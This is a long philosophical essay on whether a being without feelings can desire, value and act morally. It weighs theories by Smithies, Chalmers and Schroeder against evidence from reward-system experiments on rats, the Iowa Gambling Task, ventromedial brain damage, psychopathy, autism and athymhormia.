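Smithies has a harder time answering the objection that his theory leaves out desires that people do have. Fred Feldman describes Bob, whose car has broken down and who has to walk a long way in the sun to buy beer. Bob seems to want to take the walk, since it is the only way to get the beer, but he doesn't enjoy the thought of it. Smithies replies that Bob may be pleased to make progress towards the beer. If he isn't, we can say that he doesn't want to walk and is doing it because he wants the beer.

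Feldman's other example is a Kantian who wants to do his duty for its own sake and gets no pleasure from it. Smithies denies that the man wants to do his duty if he takes no pleasure in the thought of doing it and no displeasure in the thought of neglecting it. In Smithies's view, he does it because he believes it is right. People say "I don't want to, but I have to", and Smithies takes this literally.

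That reply works for someone who acts reluctantly, but not for Maren's pursuit of astronomy. Nobody is making her go up the mountain, and she doesn't believe it is her duty. Since she thinks marine biology is just as important, some state other than her value judgements must lead her to choose astronomy, persist with it and look for another route when one is closed. Smithies could call this state a commitment rather than a desire. But if it does everything a desire does except produce pleasure, it is unclear whether the disagreement is about more than word choice.

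The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more general difficulty for theories of this kind. Some philosophers think that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what one wants, or of getting closer to it. If so, wanting is distinct from pleasure, because a cause is distinct from its effect.

### Learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder thinks that action and pleasure are both mere effects of desire. He argues from neuroscience that a single structure in the brain causes most of what we associate with wanting. This is the reward system, which releases the chemical messenger dopamine. According to Schroeder, its output is neither pleasure nor a command to act but a kind of unconscious learning. Suppose a rat presses a lever and food arrives. When the rat registers the food, the system sends out a signal that changes the connections in the rat's brain, so that it is more likely to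 press the lever next time. If the rat also registers that the lever is grey, no such signal follows. Schroeder's definition generalises from this:

- To desire that p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

The rat therefore wants food and doesn't want grey levers. Carolyn Morillo studied the same evidence and concluded that the activity of the reward system *is* pleasure and that desires are episodes of it. She could point out that the system is active when people feel pleasure, and that stimulating it with drugs or electrodes produces pleasure. But we should also expect this if the system is one of the causes of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the reward system, and that rats deprived of the system still seem to enjoy tastes. This evidence favours Schroeder's interpretation.

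On his theory, Maren has desires if her brain learns in this way. Suppose a new method of cleaning her data brings out a faint spiral arm. If registering this success makes her more likely to use the same method next week, without her deciding to, then she wanted to see what was there, whether or not she was pleased.

The theory also implies that a creature by nature unable to move or feel could have desires. Imagine a Weather Watcher without emotions. Whenever it registers sunshine, a signal strengthens whatever habits of attention it has just been using, so over the years it attends more and more to the western sky, where the clouds break first. It never does anything about the weather and never minds what the weather is. Most people will say that it doesn't want sunshine, or at least that they are no longer sure how to answer. Schroeder can answer that we don't learn what desire is by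 consulting our intuitions, just as we didn't learn the composition of water that way.

That answer is less convincing when only the learning fails. Suppose an illness stops Maren's reward-based learning overnight. In the morning she still remembers her project, judges it important and plans the next observation. Schroeder's theory implies that she no longer wants anything. He could reply that in real brains such damage also destroys motivation. That may be true, but it suggests that we cared about the motivation rather than the learning.

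### Whether a desire without feeling gives anyone a reason

A theory that says the man with the radios wants them on has to explain why turning them on seems so pointless. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, think no such theory can explain this. They are concerned with reasons that make an action rational given what the person knows. Such a reason can be slight, and stronger ones can outweigh it.

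They first argue that the man has no reason at all. In their view, you have a reason to do something only if reflection alone could make it rational for you to believe you have one. The man can reflect that he doesn't feel like listening to the radio, that he doesn't enjoy flicking switches, and that nobody benefits. That he keeps doing it doesn't count in favour of doing it. He couldn't even discover his disposition by reflection alone, because he would have to notice himself going from radio to radio.

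Smithies and Weiss compare him with an imaginary person whom the philosopher Ned Block calls a super-blindsighter. This person has no visual experience in part of his visual field, but he reliably forms true beliefs about what is there. Until he learns that he is reliable, they say, he has no reason for those beliefs. Similarly, the man's disposition moves him to act without giving him anything that would, on reflection, count in favour of acting.

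If he *felt attracted* to turning on radios, he would have a reason. The feeling would present turning them on in a favourable light, and he could know by reflection that he had the feeling. Michael Smith suggests instead that, to have a reason, the man would have to be disposed to like it when the radios were on. Smithies and Weiss answer that people can't always tell by reflection what they will like. Someone may be attracted to retirement, for example, and then be bored by it.

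Quinn thought that the man would have a reason to turn on radios only if he thought that doing so led to something good. Smithies and Weiss reply that such a thought isn't necessary, because a hungry animal has a reason to look for food without any concept of goodness. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy likewise gives him a reason to protect Jim, although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Smithies and Weiss also deny that the thought is sufficient. If the man came to believe, irrationally, that it is good for radios to be on, he would still have no reason to turn them on.

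They go on to argue that feeling is part of desire itself. A basic desire is one that doesn't rest on any other belief or desire. A wish to take cod liver oil for your aching joints isn't basic, but the wish to be free of pain is. The argument runs:

1. All basic desires give us reasons for action without needing the support of further reasons.
2. Only affective experiences, and dispositions to have them, can do this.
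3. So all basic desires are affective experiences or dispositions to have them.

Beliefs about value fail the test in the second premise because a belief needs reasons of its own. Smithies puts this as a dilemma in his paper on moral status. An unjustified belief that something is valuable can't justify anything you do, and a justified one merely passes on justification from elsewhere.

Chalmers is inclined to think that the man does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him at least some reason to do so, though not an especially good one. But his main reply is that philosophical Vulcans, who resemble Maren, aren't much like the man, because their judgements about which ends are important give them reasons for what they do. He adds that Smithies's dilemma would count equally against mathematical beliefs, which also need justification. Philosophers commonly answer that some mathematical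 beliefs may need no further support, that intuition may support them, or that they may support one another by fitting together. Chalmers thinks all these answers are available for beliefs about value too.

Even if Maren's belief that J. needs a doctor only passes on a reason, she still has that reason. Smithies would have to show that every such reason begins with a feeling, and his paper with Weiss seems to allow that some don't. Smithies and Weiss consider someone who sees another person suffering and feels nothing about it. They accept that she may have a reason to help, because she has reason to believe that relieving suffering is valuable, perhaps on grounds that don't depend on experience. Maren is in this position at the foot of J.'s ladder. Smithies and Weiss insist only that the person's reason comes from her grounds for the belief, and not from a basic desire.

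The radio case is also a poor test of what feeling contributes, because the man lacks so much else. He doesn't judge that turning on radios is worthwhile, and it serves none of his other aims. To find out whether the lack of feeling is what makes his behaviour pointless, we should consider someone who lacks feeling but has the rest. Smithies thinks that making the man's motivation more complex would change nothing, and he is right about mere complexity. A man with a detailed five-year plan for turning on radios would be no more sensible. But Maren, unlike him, has a judgement that she can defend and would give up if someone refuted it. Her nights at the telescope don't seem pointless, even though she feels no more than he does.

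A philosopher can also reject the first premise by saying that some basic desires give no reasons. Smithies and Weiss answer that our ordinary concept of desire includes its role in making actions reasonable as well as causing them. If they are right, a state like Maren's commitment to astronomy might not count as a desire, but she could still have good grounds to keep it.

### What philosophical Vulcans value

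Chalmers considers the objection that Vulcans have motives but don't care about or value anything. He answers that they say they value various things, pursue those things because they are important, and live accordingly. He admits that one could define "caring" to require affect, but he thinks that what the Vulcans do "certainly seems to count as a sort of valuing".

He relies on Melinda Vadas's 1984 distinction between affective and non-affective desires. His wish to eat fine food depends on his enjoying it. His wish to advance science needn't depend on affect, because it can rest on his judgement that science is important. Vulcans have only non-affective desires. He points out that people often do mundane things without affect, and he sees no reason why a being couldn't always be like this.

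Chalmers observes that people often perform mundane actions without feeling anything, but the conclusion that an entity could be motivated without ever feeling anything needs more support. People often pay by cheque without any cash changing hands, but cheques would be worthless if no bank ever held any money. Motivation without feeling might similarly depend on a general capacity to feel. For example, you may feel nothing as you fill in a tax form, but do it only because you once dreaded a fine. This dependence is only a possibility, but Chalmers's observation doesn't rule it out.

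Smithies agrees that we can imagine Vulcans who act just as we do, and he calls them "hedonic zombies". Their unconscious motivations combine with their conscious thoughts to play the role that feelings play in us. Unlike the feelingless beings in Kant's lectures, these Vulcans are moved to act, but Smithies denies that their motivations are desires, so they don't want what they pursue.

Whether such a Vulcan values anything then depends on what valuing is. If Smithies is right about desire, Maren can't desire to desire astronomy, so she doesn't meet Lewis's condition. She also doesn't care about astronomy in Frankfurt's sense, and she fails Bratman's definition because a policy of acting on a desire requires a desire. Only the accounts on which valuing is a belief would still let her value astronomy, although she had seemed to satisfy most of the accounts that don't mention emotion. But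 this result depends on reading "desire" in those accounts as Smithies does. Bratman needs a state that his planner can treat as setting an end, and Frankfurt needs one that a person can sustain when it starts to fade, and Maren's commitment meets both requirements.

Smithies's theory also undermines the argument from motivation, which it seemed to support. The argument's first premise, that only an entity that can feel has desires, follows from his theory. Its second premise is that only an entity with desires can act for the sake of anything. Smithies has to reject this because he thinks that Feldman's Kantian does his duty for its own sake without wanting to, and he openly gives up the Humean theory of motivation. Humeans who define desire by its role in action can keep the second premise, but on their definition Maren has desires. Each premise is plausible on one meaning of "desire",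 but the argument requires both to be true on the same meaning. Someone could still insist that every action needs a desire that the agent can feel, but they would have to say that Maren isn't really acting when she drives J. to the clinic, and neither theory gives any reason to think so.

Luke Roelofs takes a position between Chalmers's and Smithies's. He argues that whether a being matters morally depends on whether it has consciousness that motivates. Such consciousness includes feelings and, as Chalmers notes, may also include evaluative beliefs. According to Smithies, Roelofs thinks that only consciousness can rationally motivate action but leaves open which kinds can. His view is easily adapted to valuing, so that a being values something only if it is conscious of the thing as worth pursuing and this moves it to act. Maren would then value astronomy if her conscious judgement that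 galaxies are important is among the states that move her.

Chalmers objects to Roelofs that there could be pure thinkers, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics but no senses, affect or motivation to act, and that killing one would be a very serious wrong. This objection may succeed in ethics, but it doesn't count against the corresponding view of valuing, because a pure thinker who is never moved to do anything, even finish a proof, doesn't seem to value anything.

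Joshua Shepherd asks why the motivating state has to be conscious. Philosophical zombies are imaginary beings that function like us but have no experience. They make plans and pursue goals, and Shepherd finds it plausible that if anyone can know that a painting is beautiful, zombies can. An ordinary zombie wrongly claims to have feelings, so Shepherd imagines a zombie version of a Vulcan that makes no such mistake and asks others to respect its goals and plans. Semler argues similarly in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity without consciousness could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

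Smithies resists this too. He thinks that rational belief has to be able to survive critical reflection, which requires introspection, and that introspection requires consciousness. Shepherd replies that we could define introspection by its function, and that human beings seem to draw reasonable inferences unconsciously. Chalmers allows, at least for the sake of argument, that zombies have non-affective desires. His case that Vulcans value things appeals to their goals, their judgements and the way they live. If an unconscious being can make judgements, that case applies to zombies as well, which is awkward for him. He could avoid this result by holding that a judgement of importance has to be conscious, but he would need an argument for that, and the Vulcan examples don't provide one.

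The same philosophers disagree about moral status. Van der Deijl (2025) notes that a widely cited explanation of why dogs and children have moral status, and rocks and robot vacuum cleaners don't, is that only dogs and children are conscious. Smithies thinks moral status requires more than consciousness. He imagines the Blob, a creature on the ocean floor that has sensations and thoughts but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival, and he thinks that nothing could be good or bad for it. He thinks the same of Vulcans. He accepts that it would be monstrous to destroy a Vulcan to save time on your way to work, but he says the same of destroying a rainforest, which he thinks has no moral status. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be about as bad as killing a human being even if the death affected nobody else.

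### "Wanting" and "liking"

Chalmers also appeals to neuroscience. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from "liking", using quotation marks because he doesn't mean quite what people ordinarily mean by these words. "Wanting" is the motivational pull that makes an animal approach and work for something. "Liking" is the animal's immediate reaction to getting it. Researchers measure "liking" in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar water, but gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter.

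In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported injecting rats with a toxin that kills the cells that release dopamine. This removed almost all the dopamine from the brain regions they were studying, as much as 99 per cent in some rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food if the experimenters hadn't fed them by tube. But when the experimenters put sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats did.

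The rats still had the pleasant reaction but had lost the motivation, so they showed "liking" without "wanting". The reverse matters more for Maren, and other experiments come closer to it. According to Smithies, when researchers raise rats' dopamine with amphetamine, the rats run faster towards sugary food but don't lick their lips any more often when they eat it. They will even go after foods they seem to find disgusting, and then wipe their mouths and shake their heads.

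In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge tested whether an animal could suddenly want something it had only ever disliked. When one metal lever slid into the cage, the rat got a sweet solution straight into its mouth. When another lever appeared, the rat got a solution of about 9 per cent salt, more than twice as salty as seawater. The rats learned to approach the first lever and shrink from the second. Then the researchers gave them drugs that drained their bodies of sodium and made them crave it, a state they had never been in before. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats ran to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They hadn't yet tasted the salt again, so they couldn't have learned that it now tasted good.

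The salt experiment is strong evidence that wanting doesn't always come from remembered pleasure, since these rats had no pleasant memories of the salt. It is weaker evidence against Smithies's theory. He thinks many animals can imagine things in a sensory way, and a rat short of sodium might take pleasure in imagining a taste that disgusted it the day before. The experimenters couldn't check this, because lip-licking measures a rat's reaction to what is in its mouth, not to what it may be imagining.

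Smithies also thinks that experiments of this kind can't threaten his theory. If the rats on amphetamine take no pleasure in the prospect of the disgusting food, he says, then like the man with the radios they have motivation but no desire. This reply is consistent, but it means that no discovery about motivation could count against his theory. He and Chalmers can agree about everything that happens in the rats' brains and still disagree about whether to call it wanting. The experiments are more useful against the claim that only the pleasure an animal expects can move it.

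Researchers can ask people about their feelings. Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger published two experiments in 2005 in which participants looked at faces and said whether each was male or female. The participants consciously saw a neutral face, shown for 400 milliseconds. Just before it, a happy, neutral or angry face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. In the first experiment, they poured themselves a fruit-flavoured drink and drank as much as they liked. They also rated their mood, some before drinking and some afterwards. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In the second experiment, participants took a small sip and rated the drink, and thirsty ones were willing to pay more for it after happy faces. The hidden faces made no difference to the moods people reported, and they had little effect on people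 who weren't thirsty.

The researchers concluded that the faces had caused an affective reaction that the participants didn't feel. If so, unconscious affect can influence behavior, which would support the view that emotions can be unfelt. But there are at least two other explanations. The participants may have had a slight or fleeting feeling that the mood questionnaire was too crude to detect. Or the faces may have made the drink more attractive directly, without any affective reaction, felt or unfelt. This last explanation would help Maren more, because it would mean that something can influence motivation without involving affect. We can't tell which explanation is right from the amount that people drank.

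All the rats and people in these studies were capable of affect. The rats on amphetamine could still enjoy sugar, and the depleted rats enjoyed it too, as far as anyone can judge from their faces. The people who drank more after seeing happy faces were already thirsty, and thirst is usually unpleasant. So the results show at most that motivation can vary independently of pleasure in a brain that produces both. They don't show whether motivation could develop, or last, in a brain that had never produced pleasure or displeasure. Even patients whose brain injuries have blunted their emotions, such as those who lose money in laboratory gambling tasks, grew up with feelings and still have some.

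## Moral choice in people with reduced emotion

The patients who lose money in gambling tasks interest philosophers because they seem to reason well but choose badly. The best known is a businessman whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons removed a benign tumour from Elliot's brain, along with frontal tissue it had damaged. Time's *Glimpses of the Mind* describes him about ten years later as intelligent and wryly funny. But he had trouble keeping appointments and making decisions, and he had lost much of his savings on bad investments, which didn't seem to bother him. At work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort his papers by date, size or relevance.

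In the laboratory, Elliot could list ways out of a social difficulty and predict the results of each. He also gave thoughtful answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life. After one session, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio noticed that Elliot talked about his ruin without sadness, and began to suspect that this calm was part of the problem.

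### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation centres on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Suppose a man goes into business with a friend and loses a lot of money. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposes that this region stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with the man's distress, perhaps a racing heart and a tight stomach. When another friend suggests a partnership years later, the man recalls the facts, and the link brings back the bodily state, or just the brain activity that would normally register it. This "somatic marker" (somatic means bodily) marks the partnership as a bad option, so he can drop it and consider others.

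Damasio thinks that without somatic markers all the options look about equally good, so the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and error-prone. This explanation fits well with Elliot's trouble sorting his papers.

However, Damasio doesn't think a marker has to be felt. A conscious marker works as an alarm or an incentive, while an unconscious one directs attention and biases the choice without the person noticing. So even if he is right that good decisions require a quick signal based on how similar choices turned out, the signal need not be a feeling, and Maren could have one. The hypothesis would count against her only if the signal had to be an emotional bodily state. Damasio doesn't claim that. He finds it plausible that evolution adapted a basic survival mechanism to this use in humans, and he mentions that Shallice and Burgess have proposed a marker that may be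 of a different kind.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa devised a card game to test the hypothesis. A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks, and tries to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how the penalties work or that the game will end after 100 cards. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the number of penalties in each deck. For every ten cards, the decks work out as follows:

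| Deck | Gain per card | Total gain | Number of penalties | Total penalties | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $1,000 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

The group compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, settling on them about halfway through. The patients kept returning to A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

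In a further experiment, the group measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players began to sweat more in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients didn't, although they sweated normally after losing money. The group also reported that healthy players started to sweat, and to prefer the good decks, before they could say which decks were good, so their bodily responses seemed to be guiding their choices.

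Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group had underestimated how much players knew. The Iowa group had paused the game periodically and asked players to say all they knew about it and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students these broad questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one deck they would choose to keep. At every pause, most of the students given the questionnaire knew which decks had been best so far. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report facts that justified their choices.

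This doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices, as Maia and McClelland acknowledge, but it removes the main reason for thinking that something else must have. The sweating may also have been a response to how variable a deck's results were. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the *good* decks had the more variable results, and players sweated more before choosing from those. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, measured knowledge and skin conductance in the same players. They found that people learned to choose well after they acquired the knowledge, and that learning didn't depend on a prior difference in bodily response.

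Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, reply that their hypothesis was never about whether players have conscious knowledge. They point out that several patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them. On their view, those patients lacked an emotional signal to turn the knowledge into action.

Maia and McClelland (2005) offer a different explanation. The bad decks look good at first, and in deck B the first penalty comes only after nine straight wins of $100. The patients may find it hard to give up a choice that used to pay. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients had no signal of which decks were bad, they should have done badly with the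 reordered cards too.

Bechara and colleagues reply that a person needs an emotional "stop" signal to abandon a choice that used to be rewarded. But Maia and McClelland note that the ventromedial cortex contains nearly a dozen areas. Some of its connections run to centres that control bodily reactions, and others directly to a region involved in selecting actions. An injury large enough to damage both sets would leave a patient unemotional and stuck in old habits, even if neither problem caused the other. So Elliot's calm may not explain his bad decisions.

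### Moral dilemmas after ventromedial damage

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 scenarios to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The ventromedial patients had normal moods and mostly normal intelligence, but little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. Eighteen of the scenarios had nothing to do with morality. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, and 21 were "personal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

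The groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, and to eight personal scenarios on which nearly every comparison subject agreed. For example, all six patients refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. In the 13 harder personal scenarios, such as smothering your baby to save a number of people, the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times those of either comparison group.

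Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, but that when both rules applied, they felt little horror at the killing to weigh against the number of lives saved. This is fairly good news for Maren, because people with very little guilt or empathy still gave ordinary answers to most moral questions. Such answers probably don't each need a fresh surge of feeling. The hard cases also don't show that an unfeeling judge must decide by counting lives. Maren might hold, as Kant did, that nobody may use another person merely as a means, and refuse to push anyone.

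The experiment has several weaknesses besides its small sample. The question was "Would you … in order to …?", and a person can say she would do something she thinks is wrong. The deaths were also imaginary. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients of this kind behave quite differently when they play for money in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which cost them money. Koenigs and colleagues explain that ventromedial damage blunts concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when provoked. That is plausible, but it means that the patients aren't simply less emotional than other people. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, propose that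 the region helps people regulate their emotions, in which case the injury would do more than remove some of them.

A later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage also tend to judge actions by their results and neglect intentions. They may therefore judge someone leniently for trying and failing to poison a colleague. The review suggests that they have trouble considering anything that isn't immediately present, including other people's intentions and the future. If so, their lack of horror may only partly explain their answers to the dilemmas.

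### Roskies's argument against internalism

If the patients know right from wrong but don't care, they look like real amoralists. Adina Roskies used them in 2003 to argue against motivational internalism. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
2. Patients with ventromedial damage sincerely make such judgements.
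3. In some of these cases they have no motivation to act accordingly.
4. So internalism is false.

To support the second step, Roskies points out that the patients understood moral words before their injuries and that their memory and language are intact. They use the words as everyone else does and reason well about moral problems. To support the third, she cites their conduct and their skin conductance, which stays flat when they see pictures that upset other people.

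Michael Cholbi objects to the second step because the patients' behaviour doesn't support the claim that they have these moral beliefs. We normally judge what people believe by what they do as well as what they say. Roskies answers that it would be strange if an injury that spares their other knowledge removed only their moral beliefs. The answers Koenigs and colleagues collected fit her view, because patients who had lost their moral beliefs would be unlikely to have agreed with everyone else about so many cases.

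Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply, more damagingly, that internalists are mainly concerned with what a person thinks *she* ought to do, here and now. The laboratory tests involve imaginary people or situations, whereas Elliot's trouble begins when he has to choose for himself. He may never conclude "I must stop sorting these papers and go to my meeting". If he doesn't, his failure to leave isn't evidence about whether such a conclusion would move him.

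The evidence for the third step is also weak. Elliot neglects his own interests as much as his duties, so he may be motivated to do what is right but have trouble carrying out plans of any kind. Flat skin conductance shows only that a picture hasn't aroused someone. Maren's skin conductance would presumably be flat too, yet she drives J. to the clinic. Treating a missing bodily reaction as missing motivation assumes that motivation needs emotion, which is the point in dispute.

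Internalists such as Michael Smith can accept all three steps for irrational people, because their internalism applies only to rational people. Roskies thinks this makes internalism too weak to be interesting, since it comes close to saying that moral judgements motivate people except when they don't. Smith can answer that his account of rationality would count Elliot as irrational for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. His version of internalism seems to survive the argument. The stronger version would be hard to defend if researchers found a patient who clearly drew a moral conclusion about her own situation and was completely indifferent to it.

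### Psychopathy and the rules of the classroom

Psychopaths look like better candidates for that role. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist that covers traits such as shallow emotion, lack of remorse, lying and impulsiveness. The psychologist James Blair thinks the condition begins with a problem in emotional learning. Most children who hit a playmate find the playmate's tears unpleasant and learn not to do it again. A child who hardly reacts to other people's fear and sadness doesn't learn this, and may grow up without seeing what is wrong with hurting people.

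Blair tested the idea in 1995 with a task that psychologists had designed for young children. Quigley (2015) describes the method in *Caring and the Apprehension of Value*. Blair told his subjects eight short stories. Four were about harmful acts, such as a child hitting another child or smashing a piano. The other four were about breaches of convention, such as a child talking in class or a boy wearing a skirt. Blair asked whether the act was permissible, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that a teacher can make it all right to talk in class but not to hit someone.

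Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths in secure institutions and ten other inmates. The psychopaths said that talking in class, like hitting, would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair had expected them to treat both as wrong only because of a rule. They also tended to appeal to the rules, and mentioned the victim's welfare much less often than the other inmates did. Blair suggested that the psychopaths wanted to show they had reformed. They might have known the difference between the two kinds of wrong and hidden this knowledge by condemning everything.

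Offenders who are asked to judge whether acts are wrong may condemn all of them to make a good impression. To prevent this, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 offenders with varying levels of psychopathy in a 2012 study that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. The offenders then had to sort the acts. Those with high total psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, although IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did predict how well people sorted the acts.

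Quigley thinks this method made the task too easy. The offenders knew how many moral wrongs to look for, and some descriptions gave the answer away by mentioning explosives or a scream. They also had to judge what *society* would consider wrong, which a person can know without agreeing. These are good objections to the claim that psychopaths understand morality perfectly well, but they don't restore Blair's original result, which is based on very few people and has a simple alternative explanation.

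Studies using other methods also have mixed results. A 2018 meta-analysis of many of them, by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld, found only small correlations, roughly 0.1 to 0.2, between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy were associated with opposite answers to moral dilemmas, which may be why total scores predict so little. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, however, argues that standard dilemmas test whether people grasp abstract principles and can miss a deficit in judging acts that cause distress. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people whether they themselves found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy affects both people's own standards and their knowledge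 of society's.

Most psychopaths seem to know the moral rules, and at most they understand the reasons for them less well than other people do. Their crimes are a poor guide to how someone with no feelings at all would treat others, because psychopaths still get bored and angry, and they enjoy money and excitement. A man who wants your car and isn't troubled by your fear has a motive to steal it and little to hold him back. Maren isn't troubled by your fear either, but she has no greed or boredom that would need restraining.

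### Autism and concern for reasons

Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. She relied on research that described autistic people as having severely impaired empathy. If empathy were the foundation of moral concern, they would be as indifferent to morality as psychopaths are. But many autistic people are conscientious, dislike lying and try hard to find out how they should treat others. Kennett concluded that their moral conduct comes from a concern to act for good reasons, including the reasons that other people's interests provide. She took this to support Kant over Hume.

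The writer and animal scientist Temple Grandin, who is autistic, has described a system of this sort. She sorted forbidden acts into "really bad" ones, such as murder and arson; "sins of the system", which carry heavy penalties for no reason she could see; and "illegal but not bad" ones, such as minor parking offences. The first and third categories required her to ask what a rule is for, so she evidently wasn't just obeying every rule she came across. Blair also found that autistic children could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

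Victoria McGeer accepts much of Kennett's description but denies that autistic people's moral concern is free of feeling. Some autistic people have a passion for order, and disorder or unfairness can upset them badly. McGeer counts this passion as one of several emotional sources of moral concern, alongside sympathy and concern for one's place among other people. If she is right, autistic people come to morality through different emotions. Kennett's argument could then count against the view that morality needs *empathy*, but it wouldn't show that anyone can be moral without any emotion.

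Newer research also undermines Kennett's starting point. Psychologists now distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what another person thinks or feels, from emotional empathy, responding with feeling. In 2008 Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed photographs of people in emotional situations to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome and 18 other adults. Those with Asperger syndrome were worse at identifying the emotions but reported as much concern for the people in the pictures. In a 2010 study of 96 boys by Alice Jones and colleagues, autistic boys had trouble taking other people's perspectives, while boys with psychopathic tendencies understood other people's thoughts but cared less about their distress.

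Some autistic people respond with less feeling. This may be due to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, which affects about half of autistic people and about one in twenty others. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links alexithymia to some of the answers that ventromedial patients give to moral dilemmas. But people who have difficulty naming a feeling may still have it.

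Kennett's comparison therefore no longer supports her conclusion, because many autistic people seem to have the emotional response that psychopaths lack. The evidence fits at least as well with the opposite view, that psychopaths go wrong *because* they lack it. Part of her case still holds, since deliberate thought can replace quick emotional understanding in finding out what people need. An autistic person who can't read a face may ask what is wrong, or learn from experience that someone who goes silent is often upset, and then help. But the evidence from autism doesn't show whether deliberate thought can also replace caring about people.

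### Patients who stop acting unless someone prompts them

The closest human case to complete indifference is a rare syndrome that neurologists call athymhormia or auto-activation deficit. It usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures that help start and select actions. Carbon monoxide poisoning is one cause. The patients can move, speak and reason, and some do well on intelligence tests, but they do hardly anything on their own initiative. Left alone, they may sit or lie still for hours and later report that their minds were blank. They aren't sad about this, and they don't seem bored.

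Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois describe a patient who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to start mowing. He could move as soon as his son told him to. Since a prompt from someone else can restore action in such patients, they can still carry out tasks but can't start them on their own.

These patients have flat emotions and don't act, but both symptoms may result from the same damage. The patients therefore don't necessarily confirm Kant's claim, recorded in lecture notes, that beings without pleasure or displeasure would know everything and be moved by nothing. In 2008 Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked 13 patients to squeeze a handgrip. The patients adjusted their grip when told how hard to squeeze, but barely adjusted it when offered money for squeezing harder, even though their skin conductance suggested that they still reacted to the money. The failure seems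 to occur between reacting to a reward and working for it, which counts against the idea that these patients are inactive simply because nothing affects them.

The syndrome also shows that an intact intellect isn't enough to get a human being to act. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that judgement alone moves people. It is less of a problem for Maren, because she has whatever these patients have lost. Without being told to, she starts projects, keeps them going and looks for another way when one fails. She could exist only if such a capacity can work without feeling, and studying patients who lack the capacity can't show whether that is possible.

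### What an injured brain can show about one without feeling

None of these groups lacks affect entirely. Ventromedial patients lose their tempers, psychopaths enjoy themselves and many autistic people feel a great deal. Even a patient with athymhormia may react briefly to good or bad news. When people in these groups behave well, the feelings they still have may be motivating them.

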